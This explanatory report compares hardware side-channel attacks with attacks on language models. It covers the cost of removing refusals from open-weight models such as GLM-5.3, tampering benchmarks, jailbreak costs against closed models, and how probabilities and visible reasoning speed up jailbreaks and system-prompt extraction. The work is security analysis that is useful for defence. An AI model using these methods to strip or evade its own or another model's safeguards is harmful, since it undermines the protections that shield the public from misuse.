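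In its discussion of software attacks, ENISA says that "security by obscurity" is not a valid defence, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, but its table awards up to 9 points for a well-guarded design. These positions are compatible if the points represent a delay. Once somebody has worked out the attack, they can include the knowledge in instructions, so the next attacker doesn't have to rediscover it. If the secret is a master key that every card shares, exploitation scores no points. ENISA treats new techniques similarly. Laboratories can count the time spent inventing one only until a date that the certifiers agree on, and after that every attacker is assumed to have it.

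The scores are also specific to smart cards. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, uses the same bands but complains that people apply the method to products it was never intended for because they lack alternatives. Losing one card's key can be catastrophic if many cards share it. Many connected devices, however, have their own keys, receive regular updates and face remote attackers, so counting sample devices means little for them.

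### Attacking without knowing the design

Differential power analysis, which sorts power traces by a predicted bit to test guesses at the key, needs very little knowledge of the chip. The attacker has to know the cipher, but AES and DES are public. The attacker also needs a rough assumption about what makes the chip draw more power, such as the number of 1s in the value it is handling. They don't need a circuit diagram or the chip's program, and they don't need to know when the chip handles the bit, because they can test every moment of the trace.

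Testing every moment does cost something, since more comparisons give chance more opportunities to produce a misleading spike. On the AES card described earlier, where the right key byte gave a gap of 5 units and chance typically gives about 0.3, the cost is small. An attacker who knew the exact moment would compare 256 guesses, and the largest gap produced by chance among them would be about 1 unit. An attacker with no idea of the moment might try 100,000 of them, which makes

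256 × 100,000 = 25.6 million

comparisons. If the noise in them is independent, the largest chance gap is still just under 2 units, because the maximum of many random values grows extremely slowly with their number. The true gap of 5 stands out either way. On a card with a much fainter leak the difference could matter, but since chance gaps shrink with the square root of the number of traces, the attacker could make up for not knowing the moment by recording about three times as many.

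That is a small penalty for ignoring a chip's whole layout, but it applies to an unprotected chip. In Thiebeauld's example, which is the same general kind of attack, the attacker used critical documents, presumably because a secure element has countermeasures against this sort of analysis and the attacker must find out what they are before the statistics work again.

### Learning on an open device

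An attacker who has a second device of the same type, and knows or controls its keys, can replace the rough assumption about power use with measurements. ENISA calls these profiled attacks. The classic version is the template attack, which Suresh Chari and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002.

The attacker first records many traces on the practice device for each possible value of a small piece of the secret. For each value they calculate the average reading at several moments, how widely the readings scatter, and how far they rise and fall together. These figures are the template for that value. The attacker then records a trace from the real target and works out which template fits it best. For a single reading *x*, and a template with average *μ* and spread *σ*, the fit is proportional to

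exp(−(*x* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

The AES card's readings averaged 116.9 for a 1 and 121.9 for a 0, with a spread of about 10. If the target gives a reading of 112, the formula yields 0.89 for a 1 and 0.61 for a 0, so a 1 is about 1.4 times as likely. A single reading is weak evidence, but a trace contains many. If twenty independent readings each favoured a 1 this strongly, a 1 would be about 1,600 times as likely. A good template attack can therefore succeed with very few traces from the victim's device, sometimes only one, because the attacker has already done most of the measuring on their own device.

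Template attacks assume that the readings follow a bell curve, but newer attacks avoid this assumption by training a neural network on the raw traces. According to ENISA, these newer attacks can defeat protected chips that withstand even advanced forms of differential power analysis. A network trained on RSA calculations can learn to distinguish the steps of the exponentiation and then identify them from a single trace.

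The person running such an attack may not know why the chip leaks, but they do need the practice device. A laboratory that has used an open sample must therefore also estimate how hard the attack would be without one, and the lower score normally counts. Many profiled attacks are impossible without a learning phase. Such an attack counts as impractical if the manufacturer keeps its open samples under control and formally declares that devices in the field don't offer the same function. ENISA therefore also asks about "sibling products", which are products on the market that resemble the target but have fewer protections or more functions.

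One of the best-known recent attacks was possible because the researcher could study a similar product. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to prove their identity when they log in to a website. Its secure element, a chip made by Infineon, generates login keys internally. A researcher can't choose or read these keys, which makes it hard to learn anything from the chip's emissions. Roche looked for another product with a similar chip and found a cheap programmable smart card made by Feitian. Its hardware and Infineon software were slightly different versions, but he could load his own program onto the card and use keys he had chosen.

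Roche could also make the card verify signatures, which the YubiKey would not do. Verification uses much of the same arithmetic as signing but involves no secrets, so a developer may leave out some protections to save time. He could therefore study the arithmetic with some of its protections missing.

The signature method, ECDSA, uses a fresh secret number *k* for every signature. If *d* is the long-term secret key, *h* a number computed from the message and *N* a public prime number, the signature consists of a number *r*, which is computed from *k*, and

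*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* mod *N*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can turn the formula round:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

As a toy example, let *N* = 13, *d* = 5, *k* = 7, *h* = 4 and *r* = 3. Then *k*⁻¹ is 2, because 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The value of *s* is 2 × (4 + 3 × 5) = 38, which leaves 12. Someone who learns that *k* is 7 can calculate 7 × 12 − 4 = 80, which leaves 2. They then multiply 2 by *r*⁻¹, which is 9, to get 18, which leaves 5, the secret key *d*.

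Roche noticed that the chip took a variable amount of time to calculate *k*⁻¹. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number first, but had made that number too short, so an attacker could try all its possible values. Roche used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to time the individual steps, reconstructed the disguised *k*, and used it to get the key.

The project lasted about two years, with long pauses, and at one point Roche had given it up. The attack finally worked on the Feitian card on 21 March 2024, and fifteen days later it worked on the YubiKey. It needs a few minutes with the opened device and, in Roche's version, about 24 hours of computing afterwards, which he thinks more engineering would bring under an hour. He puts the equipment at about €10,000. (He used an oscilloscope that cost another €30,000 for the YubiKey, but believes he could have managed without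 it.)

Roche did all of this without Infineon's source code. The laboratories that certify such chips have access to that code, yet the vulnerable software had passed about 80 of their evaluations at the two highest levels over 14 years. Evidently people can have the complete design and still miss a flaw that an outsider finds by measurement.

ENISA's table can be used to give the attack a rough score. Identification gets 5 or 6 points for time, 5 for an expert, 3 for equipment and up to 2 for the open card. Exploitation gets 3 or 4 for time, 2 to 4 for expertise and 4 for equipment. Knowledge of the design adds no points. The total is between 22 and 28, below the 31 in Thiebeauld's example, although a certification laboratory might well score some entries differently.

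*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how Kondziela's team at the security company NCC Group tried to repeat the attack in two weeks. They had no time to order a commercial probe, so they wound their own from thin cable. They captured the signal that Roche had described, but ran out of time before recovering a key. Publication spared them the search for what to measure, which had taken Roche most of his two years, but their attempt doesn't show how long the full attack would take with that knowledge.

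Roche used his open card to understand Infineon's method. After that he needed no statistical model of the chip, so his attack was not strictly a template attack.

### Discovering a secret cipher

Both kinds of attack described so far depend on knowing the cipher. The MIFARE Classic, a contactless card used for transport tickets and building passes, went on sale in 1994. Courtois, in *The Dark Side of Security by Obscurity*, puts the number in circulation at about 200 million. The card's manufacturer, NXP, never published its cipher, Crypto-1, which uses a 48-bit key (Meijer and Verdult, 2015, *Ciphertext only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*).

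A 48-bit key has about 2.8 × 10^14 possible values. An attacker with a copy of the cipher and hardware that tests a billion keys a second could try them all in a little over three days. Without a copy, the attacker would have to test each key on a real card, which would take almost 90,000 years even at an assumed rate of a hundred attempts a second. Power analysis doesn't get around this problem, because without the cipher the attacker has no formula for predicting a bit.

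In 2008 two groups independently worked out the cipher. Nohl, Evans and colleagues reconstructed it from images of the chip's circuits, using mostly automated image analysis, and from the messages that cards and readers exchange (*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, 2008). A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands used only the messages. NXP went to court to prevent publication, but the judge ruled against the company on 18 July 2008 (Radboud University, *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*).

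Attacks much faster than trying every key soon followed. Nohl and colleagues found that the cards' random numbers were weak and that an attacker with precomputed tables could find any key in seconds. *New Attack on Crypto-1*, posted in April 2008, describes a method that recovers a key from a recorded exchange in 12 seconds, however good the random numbers are. The most serious attack in a later paper, *Wirelessly Pickpocketing a Mifare Classic Card* by Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues, took less than a second. NXP released hardened cards, but these kept the cipher because they had to stay compatible with the old ones. In 2015 researchers broke those too, reducing the search from 2^48 keys to about 2^30, which took a laptop around five minutes.

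Knowing the design made more difference for Crypto-1 than for any of the other systems, partly because the design was bad. AES has held up even though its design is public. NXP's secrecy hid a short key, poor random numbers and a weak cipher for fourteen years, as far as anyone has said in public, and then every card lost that protection at once.

### Seeing the whole program

In white-box cryptography, the attacker has the most access possible. The key is somewhere inside a program that runs on the attacker's own computer or phone, and the attacker can read every instruction, watch the memory, stop the program at any point and change what it does. Film distributors want this kind of protection to prevent copying, and makers of payment apps want it for phones without a suitable security chip.

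In 2002 Stanley Chow and colleagues published a way of doing it for AES. A program could work out the cipher's first lookup in advance for every message byte *X* and store the results in a table of its own,

T[*X*] = S[*X* ⊕ *K*]

so that the key byte *K* appears nowhere. By itself this is useless. The entry T[0] is S[*K*], and since the S-box is public, anyone can look up which *K* produces it. Chow and colleagues therefore scrambled the output of each table with a secret random code, and built the matching unscrambling into the next table. Each table on its own then looks random, although the program as a whole still computes AES correctly.

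Two years later Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Chaker Ech-Chatbi broke the scheme by analysing groups of tables together. Their attack takes about 2^30 steps, or roughly a billion, which is easy for an ordinary computer. It relies on detailed knowledge of how Chow's tables fit together, so many companies hoped to escape it by changing the arrangement and keeping the new one secret.

In 2016 Joppe Bos and colleagues showed that attackers could extract keys from white-box programs without reverse-engineering them. They ran the programs with many different inputs, recorded which memory the programs touched and what they read and wrote, and treated the recordings as power traces. Ordinary differential power analysis then found the key in several published programs. In some cases it needed fewer than 100 recordings, because software recordings have no electrical noise. Although the attackers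 had the entire design, they did best by treating each program as a black box and analyzing its recorded memory accesses.

Public contests have tested whether anyone can do better. In 2017 a European research project invited people to submit AES programs with a hidden key and let anyone try to extract it. Attackers broke all 94 entries, and only 13 lasted more than a day. The strongest, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko, survived for 28 days, and the one team that broke it had to untangle the code and analyse its algebra before any standard statistical attack could have worked. Three programs survived a second contest in 2019, but researchers broke them afterwards. A third contest, in 2021, used ECDSA signatures instead of AES, and no entry lasted more than two days.

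The contests are somewhat unfair to commercial products. A company can replace its program every few weeks, tie it to a particular phone and watch for suspicious payments, so a program that resists attack for 28 days may be good enough. But white-box cryptography has a very poor record of permanently hiding a key from somebody who has the code.

### When statistics could replace design knowledge

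In all four cases, the attacker needed a way to check a guess at part of the secret. Knowing the design was decisive when only the design could provide that check. Nobody could test Crypto-1 keys at a useful speed until someone had extracted the cipher from the chip or from its messages. For AES and DES, a published standard provides the check, and knowing the remaining details of an unprotected card reduced the number of traces needed by perhaps a factor of three.

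Understanding a chip's design matters more when the chip has countermeasures, because the simple check stops working. This is why the people who broke the best entry in the 2017 contest did so by studying its structure rather than by using a standard tool, and it is the most likely reason for the 6 points in Thiebeauld's example. But attackers can gain this understanding without confidential documents. Roche got his by experimenting on a cheap card, while evaluators with the source code missed the flaw. If a practice device is available and the leak is regular enough, a template or a neural network can also replace most of the understanding. Keeping closely related programmable chips off the market may therefore protect a product as much as keeping its design secret, though both only delay the first successful attacker.

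## Have interpretability findings made open-weight models cheaper to attack?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can practise on a copy identical to the one they will use, whereas someone attacking a smart card has to find an open sample or a similar product to practise on. The downloader can alter the model as often as they like and keep only the version that works, without the developer finding out. Since the weights alone already allow this, research into how models refuse makes an attack cheaper only if it brings a further saving.

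### What an attacker pays for

Downloading the weights is free, so the costs begin with removing the safeguards. Few people own enough graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run large models) to alter a big model, but anyone can rent them by the hour, which means computing time converts almost directly into money.

The most concrete cost figures are for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic's researchers removed its refusals for an analysis published in September 2026. The figures come second-hand from the blogger Vonk (2026), who puts the work at about 2,200 GPU hours, or $4,400, in *Open weights, no brakes*. According to Vonk, Anthropic estimates that a team experienced in this work would need about 600 hours, or $1,200.

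The 1,600-hour difference is a rough estimate of the computing that a practised team could have skipped, nearly three-quarters of the total. Similarly, an attack on a chip takes less effort to exploit than to identify.

Tampering can also damage the model, because refusals share weights with everything else it has learned. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-8B purely to make its answers score as harmful as possible, and its accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state will comply with almost any request, but its answers may be of little use.

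For this reason, Hossain and colleagues ignore any attack that lowers a model's test score by more than a tenth. Qwen3-8B, for example, would have to score above 53% after the attack. They use only one test, but it is a reasonable stand-in for others, because tampered models that lost a tenth or more on it usually lost as much on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions.

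*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what someone attacking a closed model would spend to find one jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they think finding one with their methods would cost more than $14,000.

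By these figures, removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs more than getting past a badly defended closed model, but the result lasts longer. The owner of a closed model can block a jailbreak after discovering it and close the attacker's account. A modified copy of an open-weight model works as long as somebody keeps the file.

### The 2024 finding and its revisions

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 was a surprisingly simple basis for refusal in the open models they studied, given the variety of requests a model has to recognise and refuse. It also gave anyone who wanted to remove refusals something specific to target inside the model. Retraining can change a model's behaviour without requiring them to know where in the model it comes from.

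*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by Wollschläger and colleagues, later found that refusal is more complicated, with several structures influencing it independently of one another. The effect weakened as the researchers looked for more structures, which they say may be because the search gets harder with each one found or because a model has only a limited number.

Recognising a harmful request also seems to be separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that distinguished the two inside models. Some jailbreaks stopped a model from refusing, but its activations still represented the request as harmful. A developer who runs a probe on a closed model may therefore catch harmful requests that refusal training missed.

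*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are dangerous, too vague, or beyond the model's ability. These kinds look different inside the model, and those based on safety and content policy resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. But strengthening or weakening any one kind produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core that all the kinds share, plus smaller parts that shape how the model words a particular refusal. Suppressing one kind left other components of refusal in place.

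The 2024 account of how models refuse was too simple, but it may still have been good enough for an attacker. If the various kinds of refusal share a core, someone who interferes with that core doesn't need to know about the rest. Similarly, in power analysis, a crude assumption about what makes a chip draw current was enough to recover a key.

The GLM-5.3 figures are consistent with this. Vonk reports that the original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. The remaining refusals could come from components that the alteration missed, but nobody has shown this.

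### What retraining could already do

People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning before the 2024 finding, and Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which a few harmful examples were enough. If fine-tuning already took few resources, the newer attack could not have reduced them by much.

TamperBench systematically tests how well open-weight models withstand tampering. It covers 21 models and nine kinds of tampering. Six retrain the model on harmful material, two retrain it on harmless material to measure how much damage well-meaning users do by accident, and one leaves the weights unchanged but alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

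A separate program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the limit on lost capability. With 21 models and nine attacks, that makes

21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560

attempts, so the scores describe an attacker who can afford to search. Someone who tried each attack once would probably do worse.

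All 21 models failed, with the worst attack on each scoring above 0.74, even for the five trained specifically to resist tampering. Jailbreak-tuning, a form of harmful retraining, was usually the most severe class of attack. One variety of it averaged 0.84 and did the most damage in 14 models. But two plainer kinds of harmful retraining averaged 0.82 and 0.81, ahead of the other varieties of jailbreak-tuning, which scored 0.79 and 0.76. These differences are so small that it hardly matters which kind of harmful retraining an attacker chooses.

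Some of the models had little protection to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering. Most of the 21 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in a preliminary test, bigger models were no harder to tamper with. One kind of harmful retraining raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

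Besides testing the five hardened models, Hossain and colleagues applied each of seven published defences to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One of the five hardened models lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack began. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers.

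The defences did better against a weaker attack. When the researchers limited the attack to brief retraining on mostly harmless data, one carefully adjusted defence cut its score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same attack still scored at least 0.82 against every defence in the comparison. A defence can therefore stop an attacker who gives up early, but a persistent attacker gets through by using more compute. Developers have tended to overestimate how much more compute this takes. Casper and colleagues observed that papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small update to the weights. When outside teams tested the defences, the best lasted several hundred steps.

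TamperBench provides less evidence about interpretability. Its attack on internal representations did comparatively mild damage to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the published comparison leaves out the attack that follows from the 2024 finding. The best indirect evidence comes from one of the five hardened models. Its developers had trained it against a simulated version of the tampering that the 2024 finding suggests, but an attack that scored above 0.74 still defeated it, as happened with the other four. That attack was almost certainly retraining, given how mild the attack on representations was.

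Closing off the route that interpretability opened therefore leaves the older route open. An attacker will take whichever is cheaper. If removing refusals costs *R* by retraining and *E* with the help of the finding, then the finding saves

max(0, *R* − *E*)

dollars. Take $1,200 for *E*, the estimate for an experienced team working on GLM-5.3. If retraining the same model would cost $1,500, the finding saves $300, and if retraining would cost $1,000, it saves nothing. (Both retraining prices are invented. A real one for GLM-5.3 would settle much of the matter.)

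The finding may have helped attackers more by reducing the skill they need than by saving them money. Someone who retrains a model has to collect harmful examples, choose how to train on them and check that the model still works. Each choice can go wrong, as the ruined version of Qwen3-8B shows. A definite target probably leaves fewer choices to make, so the attack would take less skill even where it saves no money.

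### What the attacker gets

The danger from a model without refusals is limited by what the model can do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level OpenAI classes as high risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly.

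Few attackers could match the team that built the model, so this was a demanding test, although the company was testing its own product while deciding whether to release it. The result suggests that in 2025 removing refusals was not the main obstacle to misuse, because an attacker could remove them and still have a model that added little to what was already available.

Thirteen months later, the position had changed. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2,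 had scored zero.

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, uses a different measure and finds a wider gap. Vonk reports that CAISI puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar lag for the previous version, which was released in June and had about the same cyber capabilities as a Claude model from February. By either measure, someone who spends a few thousand dollars on removing refusals now gets a far more capable model than in 2025. This is because the models have improved, and better attacks have little to do with it.

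Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Vonk breaks this range down by technique. One that requires only the ability to type to the model worked 64% of the time. Another, which uses the control that people have when they run a model themselves, worked 92% of the time. Altering the weights to remove refusals worked every time.

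Only the last of these uses interpretability, and its success rate was 8 percentage points higher than the next best. If each rate comes from 50 runs, as Vonk's account suggests, the gap is 46 successes versus 50. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. At least in this test, someone who had the weights but knew nothing about how the model refuses could already do nearly as well.

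Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. This is limited evidence that Claude resists them because, by Vonk's account, its interface rules out two of the three techniques, so only the one that relies on typing was really tested. Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells a competing product and doesn't release its own weights, so it has a commercial reason to stress this danger. GLM-5.3 did have safeguards, and it refused most plainly harmful requests, but someone who wanted to remove the safeguards could do so.

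### Packaging

According to Vonk, versions of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed were online within days of its release. One person or team pays the $1,200 or $4,400 once, and anyone who downloads the modified model pays nothing for the removal.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models as of July on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with tags showing that somebody had removed their safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), published in May, reports more than 6,000 models with just one of these tags, up from about 600 in 2024. The May and July totals cover different tags, so only the tenfold rise since 2024 measures growth.

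Neither total shows how much interpretability contributed. Some of the tags cover any model without safeguards, regardless of how its maker removed them, and uploaders choose the tags themselves. Researchers have only recently begun to study these models systematically. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which describes itself as the first large-scale analysis, examined 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face and found that the number of such models is growing.

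The biggest change after 2024 was in the skill required to remove a model's safeguards. Michigan Public reports that this used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. According to the law firm Akerman, a *Financial Times* reporter used a freely available program to remove the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The program's creator says that people have used it to make over 3,500 modified models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total.

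Those numbers come from someone with a reason to advertise, but they allow a rough calculation. They work out at about 3,700 downloads for each modified model. Suppose that every removal had cost $1,200, which is surely too much for the smaller models among them. Spread over the downloads, that is

$1,200 / 3,700 ≈ $0.32

each. If the 2024 finding had halved the cost of removal from twice that amount, it would have saved another 32 cents per download. A user who would otherwise have had to do the work alone saves the full $1,200 and the trouble of learning how.

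| Step | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals for the first time | about 2,200 GPU hours, $4,400 | Vonk |
| The same for an experienced team (estimate) | about 600 GPU hours, $1,200 | Vonk |
| Removing Llama 3.3's safeguards with a ready-made program | under ten minutes | Akerman |
| Using a copy that somebody else has modified | no cost for removal | Stokel-Walker |

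(Llama 3.3 is an older model than GLM-5.3, which runs only on data-centre hardware, so size probably explains part of the drop between the second row and the third.)

On this evidence, packaging attacks as programs has reduced the effort of repeating them by much more than understanding model internals reduced the effort of devising them. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because it is easier to build a program around a definite target than around a training run full of choices. Without the 2024 finding, somebody might have packaged retraining instead. People were already sharing retrained models, and a copy without refusals is just as easy to download however its maker produced it. But a program that a journalist can use in ten minutes might have taken longer to appear.

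An experiment could isolate the effect of interpretability findings by giving two equally skilled groups the same model and budget, letting only one group use the interpretability literature, and comparing what each spent and how capable its model was afterwards. Hossain and colleagues compared attacks, models and defences, but not attackers with different knowledge. The assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is also "largely untested", according to Barez and colleagues. The experiment would now be awkward to run for refusals, because the findings are already built into free programs and the group without the literature would have to avoid those programs. It would be easier with a finding that nobody has built into a program yet.

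## What does a closed model give away, and does it matter?

People who use a closed model have only black-box access, so they can't carry out the tampering that follows from the 2024 refusal finding. Brumley and Boneh had similarly limited access to a web server, yet they recovered its private key by measuring its response times. A closed model's replies can also reveal information beyond the answer, and researchers have tried to measure how much this helps an attacker.

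### What an interface shows besides the answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the service usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Some services let programmers see the probabilities as well as the text, so when the model refuses a request, they can also see how close it came to complying.

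Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A service can show this text in full, show a summary or hide it. The reasoning may include details that a refusal can leave out, such as how the model interpreted the request and which rule it applied.

Users can also see how long a reply takes, which depends partly on its length and partly on the shortcuts that services use to save time. In one common shortcut, a quick method drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Predictable passages then arrive faster than surprising ones, so the pace of a reply depends on its content.

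### A thousand queries or a few dozen

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, a NeurIPS conference paper, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measured how much the first two kinds of information help an attacker. They attacked seven models: a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Only the OpenAI model is closed. The paper also classes DeepSeek-R1 as closed, but anyone can download its weights. Using mostly open models matters little for this experiment, because the attacks worked by sending queries.

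The attacks had three goals: to make a model give a harmful answer, to extract its system prompt (the hidden instructions that a developer puts before the conversation), and to recover text that the researchers had trained it to forget. For each goal, the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with probabilities, the answer with the reasoning, or all three.

Adaptive attacks, which choose each query based on earlier replies, took about a thousand queries to succeed when the attacker saw only the model's answers. They took about a hundred with access to probabilities and a few dozen with access to the full reasoning. Attacks that didn't adapt needed far more queries.

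Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated how much information each reply gave away, and plotted it against the number of queries on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information halves the number of queries. The adaptive attacks had slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 on all seven models. One of the 21 underlying tests differed significantly from −1, but with that many tests, chance alone would produce about one such result. The attacks that didn't adapt had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. This partly follows from their design, since they ignored the probabilities even when these were available.

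Making the replies less random also made the attacks harder. When the researchers turned down the settings that control how freely a model chooses among likely tokens, the attacks needed more queries. This seems to be the reverse of what happens with chips, where noise generally hinders the attacker.

These query counts may not apply well to the best-defended closed models of 2026. The experiment counted a jailbreak as successful if a moderation program classed the reply as harmful, whether or not the reply would have helped anyone. Most of the models tested also had little protection beyond refusal training.

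Needing fewer queries may not save an attacker much money. If a query costs one cent (an invented price), a thousand queries cost $10 and thirty cost 30 cents, and few attackers would care about the difference. The number of queries matters more when the model's owner watches for suspicious accounts, because a thousand attempts give the owner many more chances to notice than thirty.

### Measuring a leak in bits

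Kaneko and Baldwin's unit of information is the bit, and their measure is called mutual information. It starts from uncertainty. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" with probability *p*, the uncertainty about it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. A fair coin that has landed out of sight has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the odds are 60 to 40, the uncertainty is 0.971 bits, and if the answer is certain, it is zero.

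The mutual information between a signal *Z* and an unknown *T* is the average amount by which seeing the signal reduces the uncertainty:

I(*Z*; *T*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *Z*)

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. Suppose an assistant looks at the coin and reports how it fell. If the assistant is always right, the report removes all the uncertainty and carries 1 bit. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, the odds after a report are still 60 to 40, so the report carries 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits.

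Kaneko and Baldwin's main theoretical result is that an attacker who accepts a probability *e* of failure needs at least

*N* ≥ log₂(1/*e*) / I

queries, where I is the information leaked by each one. For a failure rate of 1%, log₂(1/*e*) is 6.64. A thousand queries would then correspond to a leak of 0.0066 bits each, a hundred to 0.066 and thirty to 0.22. If the bound were correct, the owner of a closed model could measure the leak and set a limit on queries that no attacker could get around.

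### Testing the bound

The coin shows that the bound is wrong as stated. When the assistant is always right, I is 1 and one report settles the question with no error. But the formula gives a minimum of 7 reports for an error rate of 1%, and 20 for an error rate of one in a million.

The mistake is in the proof, which relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects the uncertainty left after a set of observations with the chance of guessing wrong. For an even yes/no question it gives

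H(*e*) ≥ 1 − *N* × I

and therefore *N* ≥ (1 − H(*e*)) / I. With an error rate of 1% the minimum is 0.92 / I, and it never rises above 1 / I, however small the error. The published proof replaces H(*e*) with log₂(1/*e*), which is larger. From there one can conclude only that *N* × I is greater than 1 − 6.64, a negative number, and that is true of any number of queries. The paper concludes that *N* × I is at least 6.64, which doesn't follow.

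The next table compares the formula with what is actually needed to call the coin with a 1% chance of error, assuming the assistant's mistakes are independent.

| | Assistant right 60% of the time | Assistant always right |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum according to the published bound | 229 | 7 |
| Minimum according to Fano's inequality | 32 | 1 |
| Reports needed for a majority vote | about 130 | 1 |
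| Average number if one stops as soon as the lead is large enough | about 60 | 1 |

The published bound fails for the unreliable assistant too, though by a smaller factor. A service that capped its users at 200 queries because the formula gave 229 would not be guaranteed to be safe.

The paper also argues that an attacker can reach the bound, but in that argument it uses the same name for a different quantity. For the 60% assistant, that quantity is 0.117 bits, about four times the mutual information.

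For weak signals, the formula does at least have the right form. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that log₂(1/*e*) / *d* observations are enough to settle a yes/no question with equally likely answers, where *d* measures how different the signals look under the two answers. For such a question, *d* equals the mutual information. So Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives a sufficient number of observations, although they presented it as the number an attacker must have.

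A related measure, the Hellinger divergence, determines the minimum number of observations an attacker needs, up to a constant factor, according to *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024). The two measures nearly coincide for weak signals, so halving a small leak should roughly double the number of observations needed, which agrees with the slopes near −1. An owner can use this rule to compare two interface designs, but not to certify a limit.

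A second result from Richter and colleagues suggests why graded signals such as probabilities could be so useful. If someone reduces each observation to a yes or no vote before combining them, the number of observations their proof guarantees to be enough grows with 1/*d*² instead of 1/*d*. At *d* = 0.01 and a 1% error, that number is about 92,000, compared with about 660 for someone who keeps the strength of each piece of evidence. Both numbers are guaranteed to be enough, but many real cases need fewer observations.

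### The same calculation for power traces

Researchers who study smart cards had already derived a sound bound of this kind. De Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues (2019), in *Best Information is Most Successful*, asked how many power traces an attacker needs to find a piece of a key that is *n* bits long. If *q* is the number of traces, *P* the probability of success and I the mutual information between one trace and the value the chip is handling, then

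*n* − (1 − *P*) log₂(2^*n* − 1) − H(*P*) ≤ *q* × I

They also used Fano's inequality, but kept the size of the secret in the formula. As *P* approaches certainty, the left-hand side approaches *n*, so the attacker needs at least *n* / I traces. For a one-bit secret, the formula becomes the corrected bound for the coin.

The result holds for every method of analysis, even if the attacker knows as much as possible about how the chip leaks. Knowing more about the design can bring an attacker closer to the minimum but never below it.

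If the noise follows a bell curve, the information in a trace is at most

½ log₂(1 + SNR)

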